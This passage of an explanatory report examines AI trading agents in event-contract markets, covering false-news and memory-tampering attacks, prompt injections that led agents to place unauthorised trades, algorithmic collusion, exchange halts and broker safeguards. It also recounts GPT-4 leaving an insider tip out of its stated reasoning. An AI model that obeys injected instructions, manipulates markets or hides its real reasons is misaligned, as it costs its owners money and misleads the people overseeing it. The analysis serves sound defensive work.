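| The agent's stored record of its own situation | The account lost 61% |
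| The risk manager in a team of agents | Its decision flipped on 95.5% to 98.9% of the days when an attack was possible |

These numbers measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Most fake stories didn't change the trade, and when an attacker flipped the risk manager's decision, the median loss was zero. A fooled agent may still buy something that goes up. Tampering with stored information did the most damage, and the damage could last because false entries stayed in the agent's memory from one session to the next. An agent that stores a false report about a drug trial on Monday could still be trading on it on Friday, after the website has removed the story.

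Some attacks, called prompt injections, give the agent instructions instead of false facts. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the contents of a web page as text in the same input, so an instruction hidden in the page may look like one from the owner. In one test that Ren and colleagues describe, an agent with direct control of its trading orders accepted all 36 attempts to make it carry out an unauthorised action. An agent with rules in its prompt accepted 20. When separate software had to authorise each trade, no attempt succeeded.

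*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on agents that hold money, describes how an injected instruction could lead to an unauthorised trade or empty an agent's digital wallet. Crypto transfers are especially risky because nobody can reverse them. An agent that can trade but not withdraw money is a less direct target, because the attacker has to profit from the trade itself, either by selling to the agent or by already holding what it buys.

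Published figures on these attacks come almost entirely from tests, and there is no reliable public count of what retail customers have lost. Such losses would be hard to count because a customer whose agent paid too much after reading a false story would see what looked like an ordinary bad trade.

Such a story is easier to profit from in a thin market. Suppose a false report persuades 20 agents to buy 25 contracts each. In the invented order book for a contract with a 50% chance of paying out, they take all 500 contracts on offer, raise the price to 61¢ and pay $37 more than the contracts are worth. If the person who spread the report had posted most of those offers, that person would receive most of the $37. Someone who spreads a false report about a large stock has to fool many traders to move the price, and then compete with thousands of other sellers. In the obscure contract, 20 agents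 are enough, and agents running on the same model may well believe the same story, as they did when Ross and colleagues gave simulated agents false commentary.

A thin market also limits the reward. A $37 profit wouldn't justify spending an afternoon inventing a drug-trial report, and a well-informed trader might sell to the agents before the manipulator does. But a language model can write the report in seconds, and venues list thousands of contracts. The danger is therefore more from many small thefts, each too minor for the victim to investigate, than from a single large one.

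### Manipulation that nobody intended

Whether trading counts as illegal manipulation usually depends on what the trader meant to do. Spoofing, which the United States banned in 2010, means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. A market maker who posts an offer and withdraws it when news arrives may leave exactly the same record, but this is ordinary trading because the market maker did not post the offer intending to cancel it.

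A program that finds manipulation by trial and error may have no purpose in the legal sense, and its owner may not know what it is doing. Mizuta cites Scopino's argument that US rules may not hold a person responsible for building an AI trader that manipulates the market at its own discretion, if the person did not mean it to. Goldstein raises a similar problem with collusion. Regulators have traditionally looked for explicit communication or intent, but his programs reached coordinated outcomes with neither, and he suggests that regulators may have to change their approach.

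Customers' instructions to language-model agents make intent easier to prove in some manipulation cases. Someone who tells an agent to drive up a price and sell to latecomers has put the intent in writing. An instruction to make as much money as possible is weaker evidence, because nearly every investor wants that. The most awkward case is a customer who notices that the agent makes its money by misleading people and leaves it running.

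Agents also write out their reasoning, but their stated reasons are unreliable evidence of intent, just as they are unreliable explanations of mistakes. GPT-4 usually left the insider tip out of its explanation, and a model could also describe an innocent trade in words that sound like a scheme.

### Contracts that are easy to manipulate

Regulators can avoid part of this problem by restricting contracts instead of proving what traders intended. US exchanges are already allowed to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In June 2026 the CFTC, which regulates American event contracts, proposed a further test for contracts that involve gaming, war, terrorism, assassination or illegal activity. Under the proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the agency would weigh the risk of manipulation, unclear settlement and insider trading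 against a contract's usefulness. The law firm Katten lists the sports contracts that the proposal treats as likely to fail the test.

| The contract settles on | The CFTC's concern |
|---|---|
| A player's injury | Somebody could profit by hurting the player |
| An official's decisions alone | Manipulation and subjective judgement |
| One player's single action in a game | One person can decide the result |
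| A fight | Traders could profit from violence |
| A school or youth game | Adults could manipulate minors, and few safeguards exist |

Most of these contracts settle on something one person can control. The proposal is more favourable to contracts on final scores and season results, which depend on many people. It treats all contracts on war, terrorism and assassination as highly likely to fail, partly because insiders could leak or exploit secret information.

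The test wouldn't cover five-minute Bitcoin contracts, the best-documented case of settlement manipulation, because Bitcoin's price isn't one of the listed activities. Only the general listing standard would apply to such a contract on a US exchange. The proposal also doesn't treat elections as gaming. None of the categories depends on how thinly a contract trades or whether agents trade it.

CFTC review could also come too late. An exchange can list a contract the business day after certifying that it complies with the law. The CFTC would have ten days to begin a review and 90 more to decide, and the exchange could refuse a request to suspend trading in the meantime. A five-minute contract would end long before the decision, although the agency could review similar contracts together and issue one order for the group. It would probably need to group them because daily listings rose from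 about 1,600 in April 2025 to 162,000 a year later, according to Katten. Later rules may address the general listing standards and blockchain-based markets, according to KPMG (2026).

The CFTC approved a final rule on December 4, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The agency's announcement did not describe the rule's provisions, so the categories above come from the June proposal and may differ from the final text. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, so February 2027 at the earliest.

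## Trading halts, price bands and slower matching

The CFTC's listing test applies before a contract starts trading. After that, an exchange can still halt trading, reject badly priced orders or change how it matches buyers with sellers. Kalshi and Polymarket already delay some orders and charge takers fees, but their published rules for ordinary event contracts include no automatic halt when a price moves too far. Such a halt could limit a flash crash in a thin contract, provided that exchanges don't simply copy the limits used for shares. Auctions could protect people whose standing orders go out of date. None of these tools would stop market makers from colluding tacitly.

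### How stock and futures exchanges pause trading

A circuit breaker halts trading when the price moves too far or too fast. The broadest American version halts trading in all shares when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close. *Circuit Breakers & Volatility Controls*, an online guide to these rules, lists three thresholds for that fall.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Level, if the index closed at 5,000 | What happens |
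|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt, unless it is after 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 4,350 | 15-minute halt, unless it is after 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading ends for the day |

Options exchanges and CME, the exchange where S&P 500 futures trade, halt trading at the same moment. Traders can still enter and cancel orders during the halt. Each stock exchange then reopens with an auction, which collects the waiting orders and fills them at a single price.

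In 2010 the market-wide threshold was 10%. The flash crash took the Dow Jones index down 9.2% at worst, so the halt never fired, although some shares sold for a penny. Regulators responded with limits on individual shares, which now work like this:

1. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes.
2. Shares in the largest companies can't trade more than 5% above or below the reference price, and most other shares can't trade more than 10% away from it. Cheap shares have wider bands.
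3. If the lowest offer stays at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds, or the highest bid stays at the top, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause on all exchanges.
4. An auction reopens trading within a limited price range. If no price in that range works, the exchange widens the range and waits another five minutes.

CME also has a mechanism, Velocity Logic, that halts trading in a futures contract when its price moves too far too quickly. Databento's *Market Halts, Volatility Interrupts, and Price Bands* (2025) explains that CME puts the contract into the state it normally uses before the day's opening. Traders can post orders but nothing trades, so the best bid can rise above the best offer. During the halt, CME publishes an estimate of the price at which trading will resume. On April 9, 2025, after the announcement of a tariff pause, CME interrupted stock-index futures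 several times. One interruption, in Nasdaq-100 futures, lasted no more than 15 seconds.

### Whether halts calm markets

The best-known success came in March 2020, when the 7% halt was triggered four times in ten days as the pandemic spread. According to the guide, trading was fairly orderly after each pause, and the market never reached the 13% threshold. This is weak evidence that halts work, because nobody knows how those days would have gone without them, and governments and central banks were also intervening.

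An earlier halt, on October 27, 1997, failed to stop the selling. A fall in the Dow during the Asian financial crisis triggered a 30-minute halt at 2:36 p.m. After trading resumed, the index kept falling and by 3:30 had hit the next threshold, which closed the market for the day. The Dow regained 337 of its 554 lost points the next day, so at least some of the selling was probably panic. Many traders may have sold after the halt because they feared the market would shut again before they could get out.

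The prospect of a halt can make traders sell sooner, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a contract trades at 42¢ and will halt at 40¢, and a holder thinks it equally likely to recover to 46¢ or to fall through 40¢. Without a halt, the holder can wait and sell at 40¢ if the price drops, so waiting is worth 43¢ on average, more than selling now. With a halt, the holder can't sell until trading reopens, perhaps at 35¢, so waiting is worth only 40.5¢ and selling now is better. An agent that knows the exchange's rules can do the same calculation, and many copies of it would do so at about the same time.

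The guide reports research in which traders sometimes sold faster as prices approached a threshold, but treats the importance of the effect as unsettled. Whether a pause steadies a market probably depends on who is watching. A five-second pause was enough to steady futures in 2010 because professional buyers were at their screens. In an obscure event contract at three in the morning, five minutes might pass without anyone noticing, and agents instructed to sell would still have those instructions when trading resumed. A pause there would have to last longer, or the exchange would have to alert market makers and holders.

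### Why stock limits don't fit event contracts

A 10% band on a contract priced at 4¢ extends 0.4¢ either way. Kalshi's rule filing *Fractional Shares* (2026) states that the smallest price step on the exchange is normally one cent, so the contract could never move from 4¢.

A percentage band also treats the two sides of a contract differently. Buying Yes at 4¢ is equivalent to selling No at 96¢, but a 10% band allows a move of 0.4¢ on Yes and 9.6¢ on No. A trader could therefore buy No at 90¢, which values Yes at 10¢, while the exchange would reject an order to buy Yes at 5¢.

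The stock rules for shares below 75¢ come closer to working. The band is 15¢ or 75% of the price, whichever is smaller, so a 4¢ share can trade between 1¢ and 7¢, and a 50¢ share between 35¢ and 65¢. But the band for shares between 75¢ and $3 is 20%, so Yes at 4¢ and No at 96¢ would still have different limits.

The larger problem is that an event contract's price is supposed to jump. If a court settles a question, a 50¢ contract should go to 99¢ within seconds. A 10¢ band would stop it at 60¢, and anyone who sold at that price would give up 39¢ a contract. If each five-minute pause moved the band up by another 10¢, reaching 99¢ would take four pauses, or 20 minutes. One pause followed by an auction with no price limit would avoid most of this delay.

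### Bands in cents, bands in odds and missing orders

The unit used for a halt threshold matters even for shares. The first market-wide thresholds, in 1988, were fixed numbers of Dow points. A 250-point drop was about 10% of the index then but only about 3% by 1997, so the same rule would halt trading after a much smaller percentage fall.

For event contracts, a band could use cents or odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At a price of p dollars the odds are p/(1 − p), so 50¢ means odds of 1 and 4¢ means odds of about 0.042. Suppose an exchange pauses trading when the odds halve or double. For a contract that starts at 4¢, the upper limit is odds of about 0.083, which converts back to 7.7¢ using odds/(1 + odds). The table compares this rule with the two simpler ones.

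| Current price | Band of 10% of the price | Band of 10¢ | Half to double the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4¢ | 3.6¢–4.4¢ | 1¢–14¢ | 2.0¢–7.7¢ |
| 20¢ | 18¢–22¢ | 10¢–30¢ | 11.1¢–33.3¢ |
| 50¢ | 45¢–55¢ | 40¢–60¢ | 33.3¢–66.7¢ |
| 96¢ | 86.4¢–99¢ | 86¢–99¢ | 92.3¢–98.0¢ |

Price bands set in cents and in odds both treat Yes and No alike, but an odds band better protects buyers of long shots. Many customers stake a fixed sum, so overpaying by the same number of cents loses them more on a low-priced contract. Someone who spends $100 on contracts priced at 14¢ but worth 4¢ gets 714 contracts worth about $29. Overpaying by the same 10¢ on contracts worth 50¢ leaves the buyer with about $83. However, an odds band is narrow near $0 and $1, where prices often drift by a few cents as an outcome becomes clear. A climb from 50¢ to 99¢ would also take six pauses under an odds band, compared with four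 under a cents band.

In the invented flash crash, sixty similar agents pushed the price to 30¢, which triggered automatic sales of another 1,000 contracts. Either band would have prevented those automatic sales. A floor of 40¢ would have stopped the agents' selling after 1,000 contracts and kept the price above the 35¢ trigger. The odds band's floor of 33.3¢ would have had the same effect because the book had no bids between 30¢ and 40¢.

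A third design pauses trading when too few standing orders remain. The book in that example began with bids for 1,000 contracts at 40¢ or more. If the exchange paused trading when such bids fell below a quarter of their usual number, the pause would come after about 750 sales. It could also come before the price moves, if market makers withdraw their bids. In 2010, standing orders to buy S&P futures fell to about 2% of their 2:30 p.m. level before trading was paused.

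But makers often have good reasons to withdraw, such as an imminent ruling or the last minutes of a close game. A trigger based on depth alone would halt many contracts just when people wanted to trade them, and a maker who supplied most of the orders could cause a halt by cancelling them. Requiring both a large price move and a nearly empty order book would be safer. Makers will probably post new bids and offers around the new price after real news, so trading could continue. If an unwatched contract crashed, the book would stay nearly empty and trading would pause.

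### What Kalshi and Polymarket do now

The price bands in the terms of ordinary Kalshi event contracts only require a price between 1¢ and 99¢, which rules out almost nothing. Trading runs at all hours outside maintenance periods.

Kalshi's Rule 13.1 lets the exchange pause a market if its chief executive or chief regulatory officer declares an irregularity, or to reduce the risk of distorted prices. The exchange must post an explanation within 24 hours. The rule names no price move that triggers a pause, so somebody has to notice the problem first. Staff can't watch every contract, so a flash crash in an obscure one could be over before anyone looked.

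Kalshi can also act against individual traders with unusually large positions. Its *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024) replaced fixed limits with thresholds for possible loss, above which the exchange may impose restrictions, and set higher thresholds for market makers. The thresholds apply to each member separately, so sixty customers whose agents each sold 25 contracts would each be far below them.

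Kalshi has an automatic price band for its perpetual markets, which are futures with no expiry date that customers trade on margin. Kalshi's *Price Banding* sets the lowest allowed new bid at 80% of the best bid or 10¢ below it, whichever is lower, and the highest allowed new offer at 120% of the best offer or 10¢ above it, whichever is higher. If the best bid is $1.00, nobody can post a new bid below 80¢.

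This rule keeps out placeholder bids, like those at which shares sold for a penny in 2010, but it doesn't set a fixed minimum price for trades. As a large sale uses up bids, the best bid can fall, and the lowest permitted bid falls with it. If the sale takes the last bid, the band no longer applies to that side. Somebody could then bid 1¢ for a contract worth $1, and the next market order to sell would trade at that price. Kalshi could keep a limit in place when the book is empty, which is when a thin market needs it most, by falling back on the last band or on the price of the underlying asset.

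Every order on Polymarket has a limit price, and a "market order" is one whose limit is set to trade at once. The limit helps only if the customer or agent chooses a sensible one. Polymarket's order rules list checks on the signature, balance and price step, but no price band or halt.

An exchange can also cancel bad trades afterwards, as the stock exchanges did in 2010. InGame reported a Kalshi proposal that would charge a trader $10,000 to request a review of an erroneous trade, with an exception for market makers. Kalshi would refund the fee if its platform had malfunctioned. The fee would make the review useless to small traders, such as someone who overpaid by $37 in a thin book.

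### Delays on fast orders

Many event exchanges use speed bumps, which are short deliberate delays on orders. The best-known example in the stock market is IEX, an American exchange that delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, as Aldridge notes. If a purchase and a cancellation are delayed equally, the delay can't change which is processed first. It mainly helps orders that the exchange reprices while other messages are waiting.

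On some contracts, Polymarket delays only takers. An order that would trade at once waits a fraction of a second, and a maker can cancel an out-of-date offer in the meantime. In the earlier race for 50 contracts offered at 40¢ and suddenly worth 70¢, a seller whose software was as fast as the nine bots trying to buy would nearly always cancel in time, instead of one time in ten. A person or language-model agent selling the contracts would still lose the $15, because either would need several seconds to read the ruling.

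Polymarket has changed this delay repeatedly. MEXC reposted a report that Polymarket had quietly removed an earlier half-second delay. By June 2026 the delay was 250 milliseconds. Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* records a cut to 50 milliseconds for crypto contracts on August 17 and a rise to 150 milliseconds on September 4. Its order rules still list 250 milliseconds for some crypto and finance contracts, but that figure may now be correct only for the finance contracts. Sports orders have a separate delay, which an earlier version of Polymarket's rules set at one second.

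Takers found a way to exploit the delay, since a bot could send a purchase, watch Bitcoin's price and cancel if it fell. From June 5, takers could no longer cancel waiting orders on Polymarket, according to *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026). The lock gives makers the same advantage, because they can still cancel their offers during the delay. Suppose a customer orders a contract at 52¢ when it is worth 50¢, and during the delay its value moves to 45¢ or 55¢ with equal odds. A fast maker cancels the offer if the value rises and lets the trade through if it falls. The customer then gets the contract only when it is worth 45¢, so the cost of trading is 7¢ instead of 2¢. Such moves are rare within 150 milliseconds, but they would be common during a ten-second delay, which is long enough to protect a language-model agent that posts offers.

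Some delays openly favor professionals. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) reported that Crypto.com delayed customers' sports orders by three seconds but exempted market makers. According to MEXC's *Market makers exempt as Crypto.com slows retail wagers in live sports betting* (2025), one reason for the delay is that people inside a stadium see a goal before the television audience does and can buy at the old price. The consultant Alfonso Straffon pointed out that the delay also protects market makers from customers who simply predict a move correctly. Robinhood plans to send much of its event trading to Crypto.com, so the rule could affect many more small traders if it is still in force.

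In the same month, Kalshi filed for the power to delay orders. Rule 13.1 now allows delays during live events after a notice on the website or platform, without specifying whose orders will be delayed. On the crypto exchange Kraken, a delayed stop-loss order can wait noticeably longer when little is trading, because it leaves the delay queue only when the matching system processes its next event.

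### Auctions in place of races

Eric Budish proposes frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, treats them all as simultaneous and fills them at one price. Bidders who offer exactly that price share whatever is available, so they gain nothing by arriving a microsecond earlier.

In the earlier example, a customer is offering to sell 50 contracts at 40¢. When the ruling comes out, the customer does nothing and several bots bid in the next auction. If the two highest bids are 69¢ and 68¢, each for 50 contracts, the higher bidder wins and the price settles between the two bids. The customer receives at least $34, compared with $20 in a continuous market. The auction helps the customer because buyers have to compete on price, whereas a delay on takers helps only sellers who are fast enough to cancel.

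An auction protects the customer only if at least two informed bidders take part. If only one bot has read the ruling, it can bid 41¢ and pay about that, and the customer loses almost as much as without the auction. An auction can therefore easily fix a race among nine bots, but it does little for a contract that only one bot watches. Longer intervals between auctions would give more bidders time to arrive, but other traders would wait longer for a price.

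Auctions help less when agents all sell at once. If the sixty agents' surplus of 1,070 contracts goes into an auction against the same bids, with no limit prices, every contract sells at 30¢, for a total of $321. Continuous trading would bring in $460, because the first sellers get 48¢. An auction does remove the reward for selling first, but it attracts more buyers only if the exchange announces the likely price early enough for them to respond, as CME does during a pause.

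Aldridge describes a study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange's 2020 switch from batch auctions to continuous trading. Shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, so auctions had apparently been hurting the thinner stocks. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller shares lost more than before. For someone mainly concerned with small traders, those losses weigh against the improvements in trading and pricing.

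Auctions can also fail to set their own prices. European regulators found that 99.9% of orders in the periodic auctions they reviewed took their price from elsewhere, and that about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market. If one event exchange adopted auctions while its rivals traded continuously, it might copy their prices, including any false ones. A smaller change would be to keep trading continuous and hold an auction only when a price reaches its band.

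### Fees, rewards and price steps

Polymarket first charged taker fees on its 15-minute crypto contracts. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* explains that bots had been buying when Polymarket's prices lagged behind those on the big crypto exchanges and selling moments later. One account made thousands of such trades in a month.

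The current fee is the number of contracts × a rate × p × (1 − p), where p is the price in dollars. Polymarket sets the rate at 0.05 for sports, elections and its shortest Bitcoin contracts, 0.01 for weather, culture and economics, and zero for geopolitics. Makers pay nothing. At 50¢, the 0.05 rate costs $1.25 per 100 contracts, which makes any trade with an expected gain below 1.25¢ a contract unprofitable. The fee has little effect on bots racing to trade after major news. The bot that buys 50 contracts at 40¢ and gains $15 pays 60¢. Polymarket US, a separate venue, charged 0.10% of the money paid as of April 2026, according to its *Trading Fee Schedule*, so the same bot would pay 2¢ there.

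Fees could also discourage agents from trading too often, but only if the agents consider them. The crypto agents that Barton and colleagues studied mostly ignored fees until the developers moved the fee information to the top of the instructions. People's trading on Polymarket didn't fall much either. *Polymarket Fee Rollout* (Pine Analytics, 2026) found no drop in sports volume after fees began.

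Polymarket returns part of the fees it collects to makers and separately pays for orders close to the midpoint. These rewards address thinness directly, but exchanges have reason to offer them on popular contracts. During the March Madness basketball tournament, Polymarket offered rewards at a rate of $60,000 a day for the main contract on a game in progress, and counted only orders that stayed in the book for at least 3.5 seconds. An obscure contract would need far less money, but it would also bring in almost no fees to fund the rewards.

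The price step is the one exchange setting that directly affects tacit collusion. Polymarket cut the step from one cent to a quarter of a cent for its main World Cup contracts in July 2026. In the earlier example, where two makers hold a 3¢ margin when competition would give 1¢, this cut raises the discount factor they need to sustain collusion from 0.33 to about 0.56. Collusion becomes harder but remains easy for software that checks its rival's price every minute.

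### Which danger each tool meets

| Tool | What it helps with | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Halt or price band | Flash crashes, and overpaying after a sudden push | A wrong price that outlasts the pause |
| Trigger on missing orders | Crashes that begin when makers leave | Makers who leave for good reasons |
| Delay on takers | Latency arbitrage against fast makers | People and language-model agents, who react too slowly |
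| Batch auction | Latency arbitrage, even against slow sellers | Contracts with only one informed bidder |
| Taker fee | Small, repeated arbitrage | Large jumps on news |
| Averaged settlement price | Last-second pushes on the underlying asset | Contracts that don't settle on a market price |

Tacit collusion appears in no row because it gives these tools nothing to detect or slow down. If two makers both offer a contract at 55¢ when they could profitably sell it at 52¢, the price stays steady and the book stays full, so no halt is triggered. They can submit the same offers to an auction. A delay on takers reduces the makers' risk, and their customers pay any taker fee.

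### Costs of stopping trade

A halt can trap holders of a contract whose price is falling because the event has become impossible. Those who would have sold at 40¢ end up with nothing, while the people who would have bought from them avoid losing the same amount, so the halt shifts the loss from would-be buyers to would-be sellers. If the fall is a false alarm, the halt protects the sellers instead. The exchange can't tell which case it faces when the halt begins.

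Forcing traders to close their positions is harsher than pausing trading. On July 12, 2026, Kalshi notified the CFTC of an emergency rule that would liquidate certain existing contracts involving Michigan residents. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) blocked the rule and required Kalshi to honor the trades. In a thin book, a forced sale of even a thousand contracts could push the price far below fair value.

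Thin markets also make halts cheap to trigger. In the first section's example order book, the only offers below 61¢ were for 250 contracts. Under a 10¢ band with a ceiling of 60¢, someone could buy those 250 for $134.50, about $9.50 more than they are worth, and leave a bid for one contract at 60¢. Fifteen seconds later, the stock-style rule would halt trading in the contract for five minutes. A trader might gladly lose about $9.50 to stop everyone else from trading just before a result. A five-minute Bitcoin contract would expire before the pause ended, so the length of the pause would have to depend on the time left before expiry.

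Finally, traders can move to another market during a halt. Stock and futures exchanges halt together to prevent this. Event exchanges keep separate order books on the same event, and an agent connected to both Kalshi and Polymarket could switch within seconds. All the selling would then go to the second book, which might be even thinner.

In August, the CFTC ordered Kalshi to keep operating after New York's attorney general asked a court to stop its event contracts nationwide, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Uses Emergency Authority to Keep Kalshi Trading* (2026). In November, Kalshi paused contracts on what the president would say after a CFTC order, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* (2026). Officials made both decisions case by case, but a halt for flash crashes would have to trigger automatically on every US exchange that lists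 the event. Even then, Polymarket's international venue would probably stay open.

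## Limits at the broker and legal responsibility

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost roughly $440 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. A trading halt stops a whole market, but simple checks on one firm's own orders would have prevented most of this loss. In a 2013 order against Knight, the SEC described what went wrong:

1. Knight's staff installed new code on the servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but they missed one of the eight servers.
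2. The new code reused an old on/off setting. On the missed server, that setting switched on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
3. The old function no longer kept count of how much of an order it had filled, so it never stopped buying or selling.
4. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. The SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million.

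No software at Knight compared the orders leaving the servers with the 212 that had come in. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. Staff then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

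### Checks the law already requires

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010, and Knight was the first firm it penalised under the rule, with a $12 million fine. The rule covers brokers that send orders to a stock or options exchange, for themselves or for customers. A broker's systems must reject an order before it leaves if:

- it would take the customer past a preset credit limit, or the broker past a preset capital limit
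- its price or size is unreasonable, or it seems to duplicate an earlier order
- it comes from someone without authorisation, or breaks a rule that applies before an order goes in

The broker has to control these checks itself, so Robinhood can't leave them to a customer's agent. This applies whether a person or a language model chose the trade.

Brokers set their own thresholds, however, and one that suits Apple shares does little in a thin market. In the first section's example, an order for 500 contracts cost only $287 but moved the last price from about 50¢ to 61¢. A limit on how far an order may trade from the best price would work better. If the broker allowed purchases up to 5¢ above the best offer of 52¢, the agent would buy only 250 contracts and would not reach the 61¢ offer.

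European Union rules that took effect in 2018 require a firm that runs a trading algorithm to test it away from the live market, watch it in real time and be able to cancel all of its unfilled orders at once. Britain kept similar rules after leaving the EU. A way to cancel everything immediately would have saved Knight, but testing might not have, because the new code worked and the fault was on the server that didn't have it. Testing is also less reliable for a language model, which can make different decisions from the same information.

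Neither set of rules fits an amateur whose agent trades event contracts. The European duties apply to investment firms. The American rule covers securities, while Kalshi's event contracts are derivatives that the CFTC regulates. The CFTC proposed detailed controls on automated traders in 2015, but in 2020 it dropped them and adopted broad principles that leave exchanges to check electronic orders. Brokers that clear futures must also screen their customers' orders, but a customer who connects an agent directly to Kalshi has no separate broker to screen them.

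### What each safeguard stops

Robinhood (2026) listed several safeguards when it opened to outside agents in May. An agent can spend only the money in its dedicated account, and the customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. The later in-app agents also have a step for approving each trade, and Roberts reported that customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time.

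Other firms chose different controls, which Miczulski compared in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* for the financial website Finder. Public requires customers to approve an agent before it goes live, SoFi's tool follows rules that customers can first test on past data, and Coinbase relies on strict limits that customers set on trade size and spending.

| Safeguard | Error it stops | Error it lets through |
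|---|---|---|
| Separate funded account (Robinhood) | Losing savings held elsewhere | Losing the whole deposit |
| Notice of each trade (Robinhood) | Repeats of a mistake, if the customer is watching | The first bad trade |
| One-tap disconnection (Robinhood) | New orders | Orders the agent has already sent |
| Approval of each trade (Robinhood) | Wrong side, size or price | A bad forecast that sounds sensible |
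| Rules approved beforehand (Public) | Misreading the news, or obeying instructions hidden in a web page | A mistake in the rule itself |
| Limits on size and spending (Coinbase) | One oversized order | Many small bad orders |

Suppose an agent gets stuck in a loop, buying 100 event contracts at 52¢ and selling them at 48¢ once a minute. With Kalshi's taker fee, each round costs about $7.50, so a $1,700 account would be empty in under four hours if makers kept refilling the book. The separate account protects the rest of the customer's savings. In the afternoon, the notifications would prompt the customer to stop the loop early, but at two in the morning they would probably go unread.

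A deposit doesn't limit how much an agent trades. Finder reports that about 200,000 Robinhood customers had opened agent accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion through them, over six times the $250 million the accounts held in late October. Using a separate account also doesn't keep the customer's other accounts private. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts, so an attacker who tricks the agent could learn about money the agent can't trade.

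The disconnect button may also do less than customers expect. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, states that disabling the agent doesn't cancel orders Robinhood has already received. The customer terms may differ. On an event exchange, leaving those orders open could lose customers money. In the drug-approval example, a limit order left a bid at 55¢ for 250 contracts. If the regulator rejects the drug and the customer disconnects the agent, the bid stays open, and the customer could pay $137.50 for worthless contracts. A simple improvement would be for the disconnect button to cancel open orders too, as Kalshi's tool for market makers does when their connection drops.

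Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists another check for outside agents, a tool that simulates an order and returns warnings. A separate tool places the order, so the warnings help only if the agent runs the simulation and heeds them. Rules in a prompt also depend on the agent following them, and they did not stop every attack in the tests Ren and colleagues described.

### What an account limit can't see

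All of these safeguards apply to one customer at a time. In the hypothetical flash crash, sixty similar agents pushed the price down to 30¢ with sell orders of 25 contracts, or $12.50, each. Every agent was within its budget, every notification described a modest sale, and every order was far below any credit limit.

A broker could catch this if many of the agents were its own customers. It might cap the combined net sales of all agent accounts over a few minutes at a quarter of the standing bids near the current price. The example book had bids for 1,000 contracts at 40¢ or more, so the cap would be 250. The first ten agents would sell at 48¢, and the other orders would wait while new buyers arrived.

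If the story is true and the contract is about to become worthless, the customers at the back of the queue lose money because their broker held their orders. Brokers have a duty to seek the best available terms for customers, and deliberately delaying an order may conflict with it. The cap also would not cover agents at other brokers. It makes most sense for contracts so thin that a few dozen small orders could empty the book, and for delays of minutes at most.

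### Who answers for the agent

Robinhood holds the customer responsible. In its launch statement, the company says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that customers assume all risk for their orders. *Put institutional power to work*, the product page for its newer agents, carries the same disclaimer. Roberts reported that the company doesn't consider hosting an agent to be financial advice, and that it compares following one to acting on something a customer read online or heard from a friend.

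The comparison to a friend matters legally because American brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend a trade. If the agent's suggestions aren't Robinhood's recommendations, that duty doesn't apply to them. Robinhood's position is strongest for an agent that the customer built elsewhere and connected. It is weaker for the in-app version, because Robinhood chooses the available models and supplies the tools, and because the agent can place the order, which a friend doesn't usually do. Robinhood says it doesn't monitor agents, but it promised at launch that support staff can see what a customer asked for and what the agent did, so it evidently has the records it would need to supervise them.

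A disclaimer can determine whether the customer or the broker bears a loss, but it can't remove the broker's duties to regulators. U.S. securities law voids any contract term that waives compliance with it, so the market access checks apply whatever the customer agreed to.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that responsibility for an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For trading agents, that points to a different party for each kind of mistake:

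- **A vague instruction.** A customer who types "buy if the news is good" could have added a maximum price in a few seconds.
- **A large market order in a thin book.** The broker could protect every customer by writing one price check.
- **A model that mistakes an old web page for current news.** The developer could correct the fault for everyone who uses the model.

Brokers can reasonably object to refunding agents' bad trades, because a customer could let an agent gamble, keep the winnings and blame the agent for the losses. If refunds were required, brokers might also ban outside agents, and some customers would then connect them through unofficial workarounds. Limiting refunds to specific failures, such as an order that broke the customer's written limits, would avoid most of this problem because both sides could check the record.

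Developers can argue that they sell a general-purpose model and know little about the customer's finances. Under American law, a company that gives investment advice for pay generally has to register as an adviser, but the Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that publishers of impersonal advice don't. A chatbot that explains how options work looks like a publisher, while an agent that reads a customer's balance and picks trades to suit it looks much more like an adviser. It's less clear whether the developer or the broker would count as the adviser, or whether neither would.

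None of this helps the people on the other side of the agent's trades. A newcomer who pays 61¢ for a contract worth 50¢, because somebody's agent has pushed up the price, has no agreement with the agent's owner, broker or developer. The newcomer could complain about manipulation, but an honest mistake isn't manipulation. Robinhood's test terms make employees responsible for any manipulative trading by the agent, "regardless of whether you intended it", but that clause only allocates costs between Robinhood and the employee and doesn't help injured traders.

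### Thirteen questions for the SEC

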